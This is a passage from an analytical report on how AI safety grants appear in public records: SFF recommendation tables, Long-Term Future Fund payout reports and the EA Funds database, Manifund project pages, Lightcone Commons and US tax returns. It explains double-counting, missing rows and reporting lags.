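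### Grants that change or never happen

According to the 2025 announcement, Tallinn might not complete every grant, the fund may add recommendations later, and details such as fiscal sponsors may change. Pledges come with a similar warning that they are not legally binding and that the funder has to approve each payment.

The announcement says that the table contains "most" of the final recommendations. The table's 88 rows add up to $34.33 million, the same as the published total, so any recommendation missing from the table would have to be in addition to that amount.

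The public tables are less useful for finding out which grants fell through. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a $134,000 recommendation for the Center for Law and AI Risk, with "Pledged" where the receiving charity's name should be. The cumulative table still had "Pledged" there in November 2026. Tallinn may have paid a charity that the fund never added to the table, or the grant may never have happened.

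Payment dates vary even within a round. Speculation Grants can arrive months before the announcement, ordinary grants come after it, and matching money can come much later. An organisation with a pledge from the 2025 round and a September 2026 deadline could receive its last payment in the final months of 2026, after the fund had announced its next main round. The totals in the 2025 table will therefore probably differ from the totals paid in 2025, even if every grant was paid as planned.

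The fund also publishes a list of hypothetical recommendations that is easy to mistake for a list of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows what the S-Process would have recommended with another $5 million or $15 million. METR has $220,000 in the $5 million column and $1,210,000 in the $15 million column. Nobody had promised this money, and the second column includes the first, so adding them would count the first amount twice.

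### Round totals and yearly totals

The fund's front page used to list a total for each year, and Longterm Wiki preserved a copy. These figures don't always match the totals for the rounds.

| Year | Totals in round announcements | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $21 million and $21.29 million | $33 million |
| 2024 | $19.86 million and $4.1 million | $41 million |
| 2025 | $34.92 million | $35 million |

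The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* likely explains why the two 2023 rounds add up to more than the yearly total. The second round's total included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose grants Tallinn had asked the fund to include. Without that money, the two rounds come to $32.67 million, which rounds to the yearly total.

The difference in 2024 is larger. Besides its main round, the fund ran a $4.1 million round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are security features in AI chips that could help enforce rules on the chips' use. It also started an Initiative Committee that made grants without waiting for applications. Twelve of the committee's 2024 entries total $4.8 million, including $600,000 for Epoch AI and $700,000 for HitRecord. Two of the twelve are identical $100,000 entries for the same person and purpose,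 so either he received two grants or the table has a duplicate.

The two rounds and those twelve entries come to about $28.8 million. Further Initiative Committee grants may explain much of the remaining $12 million, and Speculation Grants to applicants outside the rounds may explain some of it. The main round announcement alone covers less than half of the fund's own total for the year.

One recipient's funding can also be split across these processes. The announcements list $1,146,000 for the Center for AI Safety in the main round of 2024, $22,000 in the hardware round and $300,000 from the Initiative Committee. No single row shows the total of $1,468,000.

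Tallinn gave about $2.7 million to the hardware round. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gave $1 million, and Blake Borgeson gave $400,000. If Tallinn funded the entire main round, his contributions to the two rounds made up about 44% of his reported giving for 2024, not 47%.

The 2025 yearly total is the round total, rounded, so the trend depends heavily on which series a reader uses. The yearly totals fell by 15% from 2024 to 2025, while the main round grew by 76%. The 2025 round included matching pledges, which the 2024 round did not. Without this conditional money, the main round grew by only 27%. The yearly totals are the better guide to the fund's activity because they include more of its processes, but the 2025 total still counts unclaimed pledges as money.

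### Dustin Moskovitz and the 2026 round

The fund named Tallinn as the only funder when it opened applications for its 2026 main round. Dustin Moskovitz had joined him by the time the fund published the results, which totaled $63.64 million.

The cumulative table lists the two donors' amounts separately. As of mid-November 2026, its rows for the round added up to about $63.1 million, with $25.1 million in unconditional money and $9 million in matching pledges from Tallinn, and $29 million from Moskovitz. The remaining half a million dollars may be Speculation Grants above the recommended amounts, as in 2025.

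Tallinn's total of about $34.1 million was therefore almost the same as his 2025 total. Nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. If only the overall totals had been public, Tallinn, the fund's traditional donor, would have appeared to have almost doubled his giving.

Moskovitz's support also means that the fund's grants may now overlap with those in Coefficient Giving's database. Until 2026, money from the fund's main donor was mostly separate from Good Ventures' money. The fund's table lists Moskovitz personally and doesn't show whether Good Ventures or another entity will pay. Anyone combining the two sources for 2026 would need to check for grants that appear in both.

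The full-year total will include more than the main round. The fund planned three smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million for each and results due by the end of November. Those rounds could include some AI work, but counting all of their money would overstate AI safety funding.

### Lightcone Commons

The largest entry in the 2026 table is $3,682,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop the S-Process software. In 2026 Lightcone also launched its own grantmaking platform, Lightcone Commons, which uses the same basic process as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators rank how they would spend additional money, and funders decide how much to allocate through each evaluator. Funders can also choose grants themselves.

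When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. In an example from Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the post that launched the platform, one funder wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the other $50,000. A project can therefore have several funders, and how much each pays depends partly on what else that funder is supporting.

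Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with further rounds every three months. The tentative funders included Tallinn, Moskovitz, some anonymous donors, and two grantmaking funds. The two funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, planned to contribute about $2 million each. This money could also be counted twice if the funds list the grants in their own records.

Funders who approve their final allocations promise to pay within two months, and Lightcone bars them from future rounds if they don't. The platform's final grant lists should therefore be a somewhat better guide to payments than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, although they still record commitments rather than completed payments. Funders can pay through Lightcone's entities or directly from a donor-advised fund, a company or a bank account, so the legal payer will vary.

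The platform gives matching pledges no special weight in its calculations, but it allows early grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 before a round, the first $10,000 the round allocates to that project reimburses the grantor's budget. A reader would need to subtract that amount to find how much new money the project received, much as with Speculation Grants.

By mid-November 2026, funders had decided the first round's grants, and Lightcone Commons had published a report on what they funded. That report is the right starting point for counting the round, since Habryka's $15–25 million figure was a forecast he made while funders could still withdraw.

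## Long-Term Future Fund payout reports and the EA Funds database

The Long-Term Future Fund planned to put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons' first round, and that money was among the last it gave away. It left two public records of its earlier grants. Its payout reports contain totals for a period and the managers' reasons for some grants. The EA Funds database is a downloadable list of each grant's fund, purpose, recipient, amount and quarter.

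EA Funds launched the database in October 2022 and warned that some entries might be wrong because staff were still testing it. A few months later it added a direct link to the file so that other people's spreadsheets could update automatically. EA Funds hoped the database would spare managers most of their report writing, but the Long-Term Future Fund later published two more payout reports. Together they cover January 2022 to March 2024, so readers can compare the reports with the database for those 27 months.

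The database has no column for the cause a grant supports, so counting AI safety money again requires reading each entry. The fund covered the long-term future in general, although in its last years it gave mostly to work on AI risk. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes grants of $200,000 to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform, and $22,000 for meetups of a blog's readers.

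### The $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development

Alignment Ecosystem Development is a nonprofit that runs or helps run about 15 projects for the AI safety field, including a map of the field and a website with answers to newcomers' questions. The one-line summary of its $99,330 grant lists a one-year stipend for 1.25 full-time staff to build and maintain digital infrastructure, plus web domains and other expenses.

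Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund's managers disagreed about the grant. The manager who investigated the application strongly supported it, but two others who examined it in detail doubted that it was good enough to fund. Some managers worried that the organisation was working on too many projects at once, and that its mediocre websites might give newcomers a worse impression of the field. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, was not particularly enthusiastic about any single project but had heard of many people benefiting from the organisation's help. The managers voted to approve the grant.

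The fund tended to approve a grant if one manager was very excited about it and the others were closer to neutral. The managers thought this hits-based approach worked better than choosing grants that everyone mildly liked. As with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, a grant's presence on the list doesn't mean the whole panel approved.

The report also names Ashgro as the fiscal sponsor that received the money. It describes only six grants in this much detail, worth $319,405, or about 6% of the money the fund paid in those 11 months. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, warned that the six were probably unrepresentative of the average grant.

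The explanations can also lean in favor of a grant. For *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the fund member most excited about each grant wrote its summary. But some write-ups include second thoughts. Zhang was unsure about the Manifold Markets grant when recommending it and later felt really good about it. By June 2023, Zhang was more confused about its value, partly because money had become scarcer and $200,000 could have paid for something else.

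### Why the fund gave less after April 2023

The database lists only successful applications. The payout reports also give the number of unsuccessful ones, which greatly affects how a reader interprets the fund's spending.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 16 months | 11 months |
| Recommended | $13.0 million | $6.29 million |
| Paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
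| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Average paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Asked for no public report | 52 grantees, $1.41 million | 13 grantees, $529,819 |
| Asked for anonymity in the report | No figure | 25 grantees, $790,251 |

Monthly spending fell by 36% between the two periods. The fund was short of money, but someone who saw only the database might conclude that it had run short of good applicants. According to Bergal and colleagues, applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022, and in mid-2023 it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that still met them. Zhang and colleagues add that the standards rose several more times and peaked around September 2023.

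Unlike the database, the reports also include some information about the fund's donors. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. It then agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to a total of $3.5 million, and small donors gave enough to reach that limit. Open Philanthropy's grant list therefore overlaps with the fund's.

### Recommended grants that the fund had not paid

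Between May 2023 and March 2024, the fund accepted 159 applications and paid 141 grants. It recommended $927,445 more than it paid. Timing may explain some of this gap. For example, the previous report includes a $220,000 stipend for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, which the fund had approved but not yet paid. If Turner received the money after April 2023, it would belong in the earlier period's recommended total and the later period's paid total.

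The totals in the fund's reports can be confusing. The April 2019 report has the line "Total distributed: $923,150", but the grants it listed were recommendations that the Centre for Effective Altruism still had to check. The heading of Bergal and colleagues' report gives total grants of $12.6 million, while the text gives $12.16 million paid. The text is probably right, because the heading and paid total match exactly in the next report, and $12.6 million looks like $12.16 million with a digit missing.

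### Anonymised rows and missing rows

Some grantees asked the fund to remove only their names, which would leave their grants in the record, while others asked it to leave out their grants altogether.

An anonymised row still shows the grant's purpose and amount. One from 2023–24 lists $17,000 for independent research on the security of new biotechnology. A reader can classify this grant as biosecurity and include it in a total, but can't check whether the same person appears in another funder's list. This check matters here because the researcher had found outside funding for most of the period and the $17,000 made up the difference.

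Thirteen grants from 2023–24 are missing from the EA Funds database. The payout report includes them only as part of a $529,819 total, so nobody outside the fund can tell how much of that money went to AI safety.

The missing grants made up 9.9% of the money the fund paid in that period, and the anonymised grants another 14.7%. The public list therefore covered about 90% of the money but named the recipients of only about 75%. In the earlier period, the missing grants made up 11.6%, but Bergal and colleagues give no separate count of anonymised grants, so it isn't clear whether requests for privacy became more common.

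Zhang and colleagues also describe about 10% of the fund's grants as anonymous. This is consistent with the missing grants from 2023–24, which were 9% of the total by number. Anonymised and missing grants together were 27%.

The missing grants averaged about $41,000 in 2023–24, slightly more than the average for all grants. In the earlier period they averaged about $27,000, compared with $37,000 for all grants.

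Other applications could be missing from both records. If EA Funds was uncomfortable funding a private grant itself, it could ask to send the application to private donors or another large funder. The fund's reports mention some referrals without giving reasons. Two referrals in the earlier period totaled $501,000, far more per application than the fund usually gave.

### The dispute over optional reports

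By December 2021, EA Funds had made public reports optional, so grantees could ask for this privacy. Declining a public report would very rarely affect an individual's or a new organisation's chances of funding, but it might slightly reduce an established organisation's chances.

Several people had told EA Funds that they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Some applicants might worry about future jobs, for instance, or want to keep funding for mental health support private. EA Funds wanted the Long-Term Future Fund to be a good default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and it judged that funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

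Commenters on the announcement said that donors could no longer judge what they were paying for. One doubted that mental health support was among the best ways to improve the long-term future and wanted to know if the fund was paying for it. They suggested publishing the kind of grant and the amount without the recipient's name. EA Funds liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even very broad categories.

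The criticism became harsher after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism, and critics thought the movement's charities should now rely less on trust. One critic would let managers keep their reasoning private but wanted a proper account of where the money went. A grantmaker at the fund replied that it was already much more transparent than most institutions, and that proving there was no fraud would take auditors, because a list of grantees couldn't prove it.

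EA Funds' interim head said that most projects had public reports, that trustees oversaw large grants, and that the funds were mainly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement. A critic pointed out that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, was recommending funds like these to "most people". This was a good point, because most people know nothing about the managers.

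In another answer, the interim head wrote that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders so that donors' money would not go to projects the donors couldn't see. This is hard to reconcile with the payout reports, which count among the fund's own grantees 65 that have no public entry, with grants totaling $1.94 million. EA Funds therefore cannot have referred all of the private grants.

One critic proposed letting donors restrict their gifts to publicly reported grants. The interim head expected this to change nothing, because the fund could use other donors' money for the private ones. The arithmetic supports this, since about 10% of the money went to missing grants, and restrictions would have limited those grants only if they covered more than 90% of donations. But this doesn't address the critics' main complaint, which was that they couldn't check the fund's decisions.

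A commenter also mentioned the UK accounts of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. These accounts list organisations that received larger grants but leave out individuals. Another commenter expected nearly all the private grants to go to individuals, so the accounts may reveal few of the missing grants.

By 2024, Zhang had become slightly more opposed to anonymous grants. The fund had originally offered privacy for sensitive personal reasons and, less often, for research that could be dangerous to publicise. Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for it just because it can be annoying to have their funding sources made public. Zhang thought this was understandable for each person but left everyone less informed. At least one other manager disagreed.

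Applications almost doubled, from 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the policy. Interest in AI risk was growing anyway, and EA Funds published no estimate of the policy's effect. The evidence for the commenter's compromise is better. Thirty-eight grantees asked for some privacy in 2023–24, and 25 of them accepted a public row without their name. Those 25 had received about 60% of the money involved, so the fund could protect most of the people who asked for privacy and still show donors what it had paid for.

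### No payout report after March 2024

The payout reports took months to appear, as their dates on the Effective Altruism Forum show.

| End of period | Report posted | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 18 January 2022 | 5.6 months |
| December 2021 | 18 August 2022 | 7.6 months |
| April 2023 | 2 August 2023 | 3.1 months |
| March 2024 | 12 June 2024 | 2.4 months |

The lag between the end of each period and its report shrank, but the last two reports covered such long periods that some grants still took more than a year to appear. A grant from January 2022 appeared in a report about 19 months later, and one from May 2023 appeared after 13. EA Funds intended to add database entries soon after each payment. If it did, the database was much faster than the reports.

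The Long-Term Future Fund's June 2024 payout report appears to have been its last. The fund stayed open for another 28 months after the period that report covers, and no payout report describes the grants from that time. EA Funds still published a payout report for its Animal Welfare Fund on 23 January 2025, covering October to December 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund may have stopped publishing reports because it relied heavily on managers who spent most of their time on other work.

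For grants after March 2024, readers no longer have the managers' reasoning. The database can still include anonymised rows, but only the payout reports gave the number and value of grants missing from the public record, so the record's coverage of this later period is unknown.

### Checking the $35 million

EA Funds reports that the Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million. The database page covers four funds together and doesn't total the money granted. To compare the database with the reported figure, a reader has to download the file, select the Long-Term Future Fund and add up its rows.

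The result can be tested against the payout reports. The database dates grants by quarter, and the first report ends in April 2023, one month into a quarter, so neither report can be checked alone. Together they cover exactly nine quarters, from the start of 2022 to March 2024. The fund paid 468 grants worth $17.52 million in that time, about half of its lifetime total.

Without the 65 missing grants, the database should have about 403 rows for those quarters, totaling $15.58 million. A much lower total would suggest that EA Funds left out some public grants. A total up to $1.8 million higher could mean the rows include grants the fund had recommended but not yet paid when managers wrote the reports.

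The lifetime total is harder to check because EA Funds doesn't say whether it includes private grants. If the total includes them, the public rows should add up to no more than about $33 million. If the public rows alone come to nearly $35 million, EA Funds probably calculated its total from them, and the fund's actual giving was at least $37 million. As of April 2026, the database's latest grants were from 2025, so any grants from the fund's last months would widen the gap.

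Either the fund slowed down sharply after March 2024, a period with no reports, or its stated count of "820+" grants leaves out many. In 2023–24 the fund paid about 13 grants a month. At that pace, it would have made about 360 more between April 2024 and its closure. Adding those to the 468 from the previous 27 months gives 828, which leaves almost none for 2017 to 2021, when the fund was already active.

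### The closure and the Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure on 11 August 2026. The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives that date for the posts about both the old fund and its replacement. By November, EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* had replaced the fund's main page. A legacy page remained, but the fund no longer took applications or donations.

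Caleb Parikh, who had led the fund, explained the decision in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers wanted to step back. Parikh thought donors had trusted them in particular, so a new team using the old name would have started with a reputation it hadn't earned. He also mentioned that many other funders now make AI safety grants and that the managers had other valuable work to do.

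Another of Parikh's reasons was that some of the grants Parikh was most excited about, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to policy, created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that now runs EA Funds. Over time, Parikh began to limit which grants to consider. The fund's record is therefore an imperfect guide to what its managers thought most worth funding.

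The fund had about $3.7 million left. It set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other long-term projects, to be distributed mainly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. Anyone tracing the last grants will need to check Lightcone's report as well as the database. The $0.9 million could appear in both funds' lists.

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, mostly for new projects. The fund plans to publish quarterly reports with write-ups of representative grants and breakdowns by cause and grant size. The reports' totals will include private grants, so readers should again be able to calculate what share of the fund's grants the public record covers. The breakdown by cause will partly make up for the database's lack of a cause column.

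The new fund has also changed how a grant becomes private. Under the 2021 policy, grantees could choose to have no public report. According to the Transformative AI Fund's launch post, the fund and the grantee now decide together that the work should not be public. This should prevent grantees from opting out merely because they find publicity annoying, though much will depend on how willing the fund is to refuse them.

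EA Funds asked readers to judge the new fund by its reports and promised the first quarterly report before the end of 2026, but it had not published any by early December.

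## Manifund's public project pages

A project's page on Manifund goes up before anyone has agreed to fund it, and funding offers, the reasons for them and the project's results appear there as people post them. EA Funds, by contrast, writes about a grant after paying it, sometimes more than a year later.

### From proposal to payment

Anyone can post a proposal for a project with a public benefit. Manifund asks applicants to describe the work, set a minimum amount and a deadline, and sign a grant agreement. Each proposal also has a funding goal. Donors and regrantors make offers on the project's page. An offer locks part of their balance without moving it. If the offers reach the minimum by the deadline and Manifund approves the grant, the project gets the money.

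Suppose Lena, a researcher, sets a funding goal of $40,000 and a minimum of $10,000. One regrantor offers $6,000, which is below her minimum, so Manifund can't pay her yet. A second donor offers $5,000, and Manifund can now pay her $11,000. Anyone who took her goal as the size of the grant would overstate it by $29,000.

Regrantors sometimes decide to fund a project before it submits a proposal. The largest single regrant in *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's dashboard of its regranting programme, is $200,000 for Forethought, which researches how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. The regrantor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, wrote, "I asked Forethought to apply."

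A project page shows the proposal, the amounts, the accounts that gave them, and a public comment thread. Manifund labels some comments as grant rationales, progress updates or final reports. Removed comments leave a placeholder in the thread. The page shows only approximate dates for comments, such as "over 2 years ago", but the underlying data have exact times.

A project page doesn't show who funded a regrantor's budget. According to Manifund's review of 2023, an anonymous donor called "D" funded the large budgets that year, and Manifund funded the small ones, mainly from a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant. A gift under a regrantor's name is therefore good evidence of who chose the project, but not of who funded it.

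Ordinary donors can be hard to identify too. Neither an account's username nor its display name has to be a legal name. An account can also represent a fund with several donors, such as AISTOF.

Manifund says that everything about it is public, so any private grants missing from its pages probably went through other funders.

### Timaeus from 2023 to 2026

Timaeus studied how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In its first proposal, in 2023, it requested funding for a six-month test of whether this approach was viable. In response to a question on Manifund's form about other funding, Timaeus wrote that it had secured none but had applied to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evan Hubinger gave $100,000, and three other regrantors followed. According to Manifund's fundraising post *Regranting in 2026*, the four gave a total of $143,000 in August 2023.

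Timaeus came back around the middle of 2024 with a much larger request. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* asked for $670,000 over eight months, including $355,000 for researchers and $55,000 for computing. It proposed four projects:

- a safety test based on a model's internal workings and not only its behaviour
- a way to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger
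- a study of why safety training may hide deceptive behaviour without removing it
- a study of jailbreaks that use very long prompts

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, commented that the team had executed well, but that he had not evaluated the research in depth and didn't want others to defer to him on it. He disclosed two small conflicts of interest: he advised Timaeus informally, and its founder worked from FAR.AI's office. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, approved the grant and wrote that such conflicts were acceptable if people declared them.

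Timaeus received $80,680, or 12% of its request. Around the start of 2025, it posted that it had moved straight to the safety test and expected to finish by the end of March. Its final report came in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work stopped. By then, Timaeus had not published the safety test, though some of the ideas had gone into a later paper. It had not built a backdoor detector or done the jailbreak study. The work on deceptive behaviour had led to a position paper and further research.

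Few funders' public records would show this much about a grant that didn't go to plan. But the funding shortfall makes it hard to judge Timaeus by the original list, and Timaeus wrote the final report itself.

Manifund views the 2023 grant much more favorably. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant, and Manifund calculates that a $143,000 "stake" would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. This is weak evidence of impact because it treats a later funder's grant as a market price, and by mid-2024 Timaeus had already raised $800,000 from Manifund and three other funders. Manifund also chose this example for a post asking for donations.

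### Regranting budgets and totals

Manifund launched regranting in 2023 and planned to give away about $2 million in the second half of that year. Five regrantors had budgets of up to about $400,000 each, and eleven had about $50,000 each.

| Programme | Budget | Given by regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.4 million in large budgets, $400,000 in small ones | About $1.92 million |
| January 2024 to March 2025 | — | About $1.2 million, by subtraction |
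| "2025" (April 2025 to June 2026) | $2.1 million | $2.0 million |
| 2026 | At least $2 million sought, with a target of $5 million | Manifund still raising money in the second half of 2026 |

The 2023 figure is the total of all grants that year minus $95,000 from unaffiliated donors. It is higher than the original budgets, partly because Manifund gave Hubinger more money after he proved unusually active. The second row is the dashboard's $5.1 million total minus the 2023 and 2025 programmes, so its accuracy depends on how well those sources match.

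The "2025" programme includes grants made in 2026, so its total is not a calendar-year figure. The dashboard's 146 grants for that programme add up to about $1.14 million for April to December 2025 and $840,000 for the first half of 2026. All $365,000 of Forethought's regrants, for example, date from February 2026.

An announced budget also doesn't mean that the regrantor spent it. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund named for 2025 have no grants in the dashboard's list for that programme.

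For 2026, Manifund wanted to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each if it could raise $5 million. Its list *Who we'd like as regrantors* names people Manifund hoped to recruit, not all of whom had agreed, so it shouldn't be read as a list of funders. Manifund also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own to join as regrantors. In their case, the person named on the project page will usually be the one paying.

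Regranting made up about 93% of the money Manifund handled in 2023 but only 31% of its all-time total by November 2026. In total, Manifund sent projects $2.06 million in 2023, about $5.9 million in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026. Subtracting these from the all-time total of $18 million leaves roughly $3 million for 2024. AISTOF alone gave $1.75 million through its account in 2025 and another $2.77 million in 2026 by 1 November, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

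### Why the sums differ

The most common mistake is probably counting offers as completed donations. The Manifund page for the Falcon Fund, a programme that regrantor Marcus Abramovitch leads, listed $272,000 in contributions on 1 November 2026, but the *Bulletin* found only $163,000 in completed donations on the platform. At the end of 2023, regrantors recommended more money in grants than Manifund had in their budgets, and Manifund turned down two grants it would normally have approved.

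Money can also reach a project's Manifund account well before it reaches a bank. By its 2023 review, Manifund had sent projects $2.06 million, but users had withdrawn only $1.62 million, so at least $440,000 was still on the platform. Someone matching a gift with a bank transfer or tax return may therefore find that the date on the project page is too early.

Totals for regrantors leave out money from other donors to the same project. Lightcone Infrastructure, for instance, received $135,000 from four regrantors in the 2025 programme but raised $238,000 overall. Donors' totals can be higher than projects' totals because Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its own costs.

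Some of the money comes back, because Manifund also handles investments and loans. AISTOF, for example, arranged investments of $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch. Manifund's general policy is to return any repayment or proceeds to the regrantor's account. If Ink & Switch repaid its loan and AISTOF gave the money to someone else, the same $400,000 would appear in two outgoing payments.

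The totals also differ in date and definition. Manifund's front-page figure for regranting is $5.64 million, about half a million dollars more than the dashboard's. At least some of the difference comes from later grants. Manifund's regrantor profile page *Neel Nanda* lists gifts of $15,000 and $5,400 from about August 2026, after the dashboard's last entries.

An older mismatch is easier to explain. Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, a funding application, reports 128 projects and about $3.3 million over the previous year, while the 2023 review reports 88 projects and $2.06 million. In early 2024, Manifund handled $1.35 million for 33 projects in ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Adding these to the review's totals gives 121 projects and $3.41 million, close enough to the application's figures to suggest that they include ACX Grants.

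**Impact certificates**, which are shares in the credit for a charitable project, add a different kind of payment. Investors buy them to fund the work, and if a funder later awards the project a prize, the shareholders get part of it. Suppose an investor pays $1,000 for a tenth of a project that later wins $20,000. The investor receives $2,000 of the prize, so the project's team ends up with $19,000, but adding the investment and the prize would give $21,000.

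Certificates made up 34 of the 88 projects in 2023 but only $45,000 of the money, so they can badly distort a count of projects while hardly changing total funding. Most came from small forecasting rounds. By spring 2024 Manifund had become less excited about certificates, because investors were hard to find and it still had no example of them leading to better funding decisions.

With **donation credits**, one person chooses the project and another pays for it. In August 2024, Manifund ran a $200,000 round called EA Community Choice for projects in the effective altruism (EA) community. Under the rules in Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, users got $100 in credits to give away, plus another $100 for each of several kinds of involvement, such as volunteering at a conference or working full-time at an EA organisation. Credits were first come, first served, up to a total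 of $100,000.

In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, one participant says he and his partner decided together how to give away his $600 because the credits ran out before his partner could claim any. The post thanks an anonymous donor for the money, so three people had a part in gifts that Manifund recorded under one account.

Another $100,000 went to matching the users' choices through quadratic funding, which favours projects with many supporters. In the standard formula, each project's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. Ten gifts of $10 score 1,000, while a single gift of $100 scores 100. Manifund paid the match from a separate account, "EA Community Choice", which looks like another donor on project pages. The account paid $2,566 to the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $29 to a project on charity evaluation.

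Manifund's page for the round, *EA Community Choice*, shows a total of $978,000, almost five times the size of the round. This is probably because the page adds up everything its 35 active projects have raised, including money from other donors and other times. Little of the round's money went to AI safety, and anyone adding up funding for the field should check each project.

### Fast, detailed and small

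For new grants, Manifund has the shortest reporting lag of the five records. Offers become public as soon as donors make them, and Manifund can get money to a grantee within a week of a recommendation. Results take much longer to appear, as Timaeus's final report shows.

The reasons regrantors give are unusually candid, but not every gift has one. On the dashboard, three of Forethought's five regrantors explained their gifts, while the two who gave the least, $10,000 and $5,000, did not. The comments are also public endorsements, which Manifund hopes will help grantees raise more money. A regrantor with serious doubts about a friend's project might prefer to say nothing.

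Manifund accounts for only about 1% of the 2025 giving in the *Bulletin*'s table and under 0.5% of what the *Bulletin* expects for 2026. Both shares are a little too high for AI safety alone, because Manifund also funds other causes. The regranting programme itself has paid for a pilot study on reducing the need for sleep and a project to increase organ donation.

Manifund looks much bigger by number of projects than by money granted. It funded 144 projects in 2025, compared with 232 grants in Coefficient Giving's two lists. Studying the field by counting entries would therefore give Manifund's small grants far too much weight.

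About half of the 146 grants in the 2025 regranting programme were for $5,000 or less, while four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the money. The small grants were partly by design, as Manifund told regrantors that it preferred small, fast grants within their own networks, and that an organisation that had already raised $1 million was probably known to larger funders. Regrantors sometimes ignored this guidance. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000 to Lightcone, an established organisation, while admitting that it wasn't the kind of grant he had planned to make.

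Manifund's project pages are a good source on how new researchers and organisations get their first funding, and on what some well-connected people in the field thought of them, but they are a poor guide to the field's overall priorities.

### Downloading the data

Anyone can query Manifund's data without an account. A public interface returns projects, comments and users in batches of 100, newest first, and a date setting retrieves older ones. Project records keep completed transactions separate from offers, so a careful count should use the transactions and check the type of each. Manifund also runs a server that lets AI assistants search the same data.

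Trace, a wider database of AI safety funding that Manifund launched in August 2026, is the easier source for a spreadsheet. Manifund's *Announcing Trace* offers all of the database's grants for download. By November, Trace had more than 4,900 grants, including Manifund's own, from over 800 funders.

Manifund's *Trace* is less reliable than the project pages in two respects. According to *Trace*, AI assigned most of the cause labels, which may be wrong, and some totals for funders that don't report their giving are guesses. Only 9% of the $47 million it lists for AISTOF comes from individual grants.

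## US tax returns: Form 990 and Form 990-PF

Trace relies on guesses for some funders that don't report their giving. If one of those funders is a US charity or private foundation, its tax return contains the actual total it gave, and an officer signs the return under penalties of perjury.

### Who files which return

According to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page in the news organisation's free Nonprofit Explorer, an organisation with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file the shorter Form 990-EZ. An organisation with less than $50,000 in revenue only has to send the IRS an electronic postcard confirming that it still exists. Private foundations must file the full Form 990-PF, whatever their size.

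| Who gives the money | Return | Recipients the public can see | Donors the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Form 990 | US organisations that received more than $5,000, by name; foreign organisations and all individuals, without names | None by name |
| Private foundation | Form 990-PF | Every recipient by name, including individuals | Everyone who gave $5,000 or more |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Form 990 | The same as for a public charity | None by name |
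| Ordinary company, including an LLC | None | None | None |

**Schedule I** is the part of Form 990 that covers grants within the US. It lists each organisation that received more than $5,000 during the year, with its name, its tax number, and the total amount and purpose of its funding. Several grants can therefore share a line. For example, if one charity paid all five of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommended grants to Lightcone Infrastructure in the same tax year, its Schedule I could show only a single line of about $2.5 million. A charity that runs donor-advised funds lists the grants from all its accounts together, without naming the adviser who recommended each one.

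Schedule I groups grants to individuals by type instead of listing each one. A charity that paid stipends to a dozen researchers would report the type of grant, the number of recipients and the total amount.

**Schedule F** covers grants abroad. Each foreign organisation that received more than $5,000 gets its own line, which gives only a region, a purpose and an amount, without naming the recipient. Many AI safety organisations are in the UK, and a US charity's grant to one of them might appear as $300,000 to "Europe" for research. A reader who already knows the amount may recognise the grant, but can't find it by searching for the recipient.

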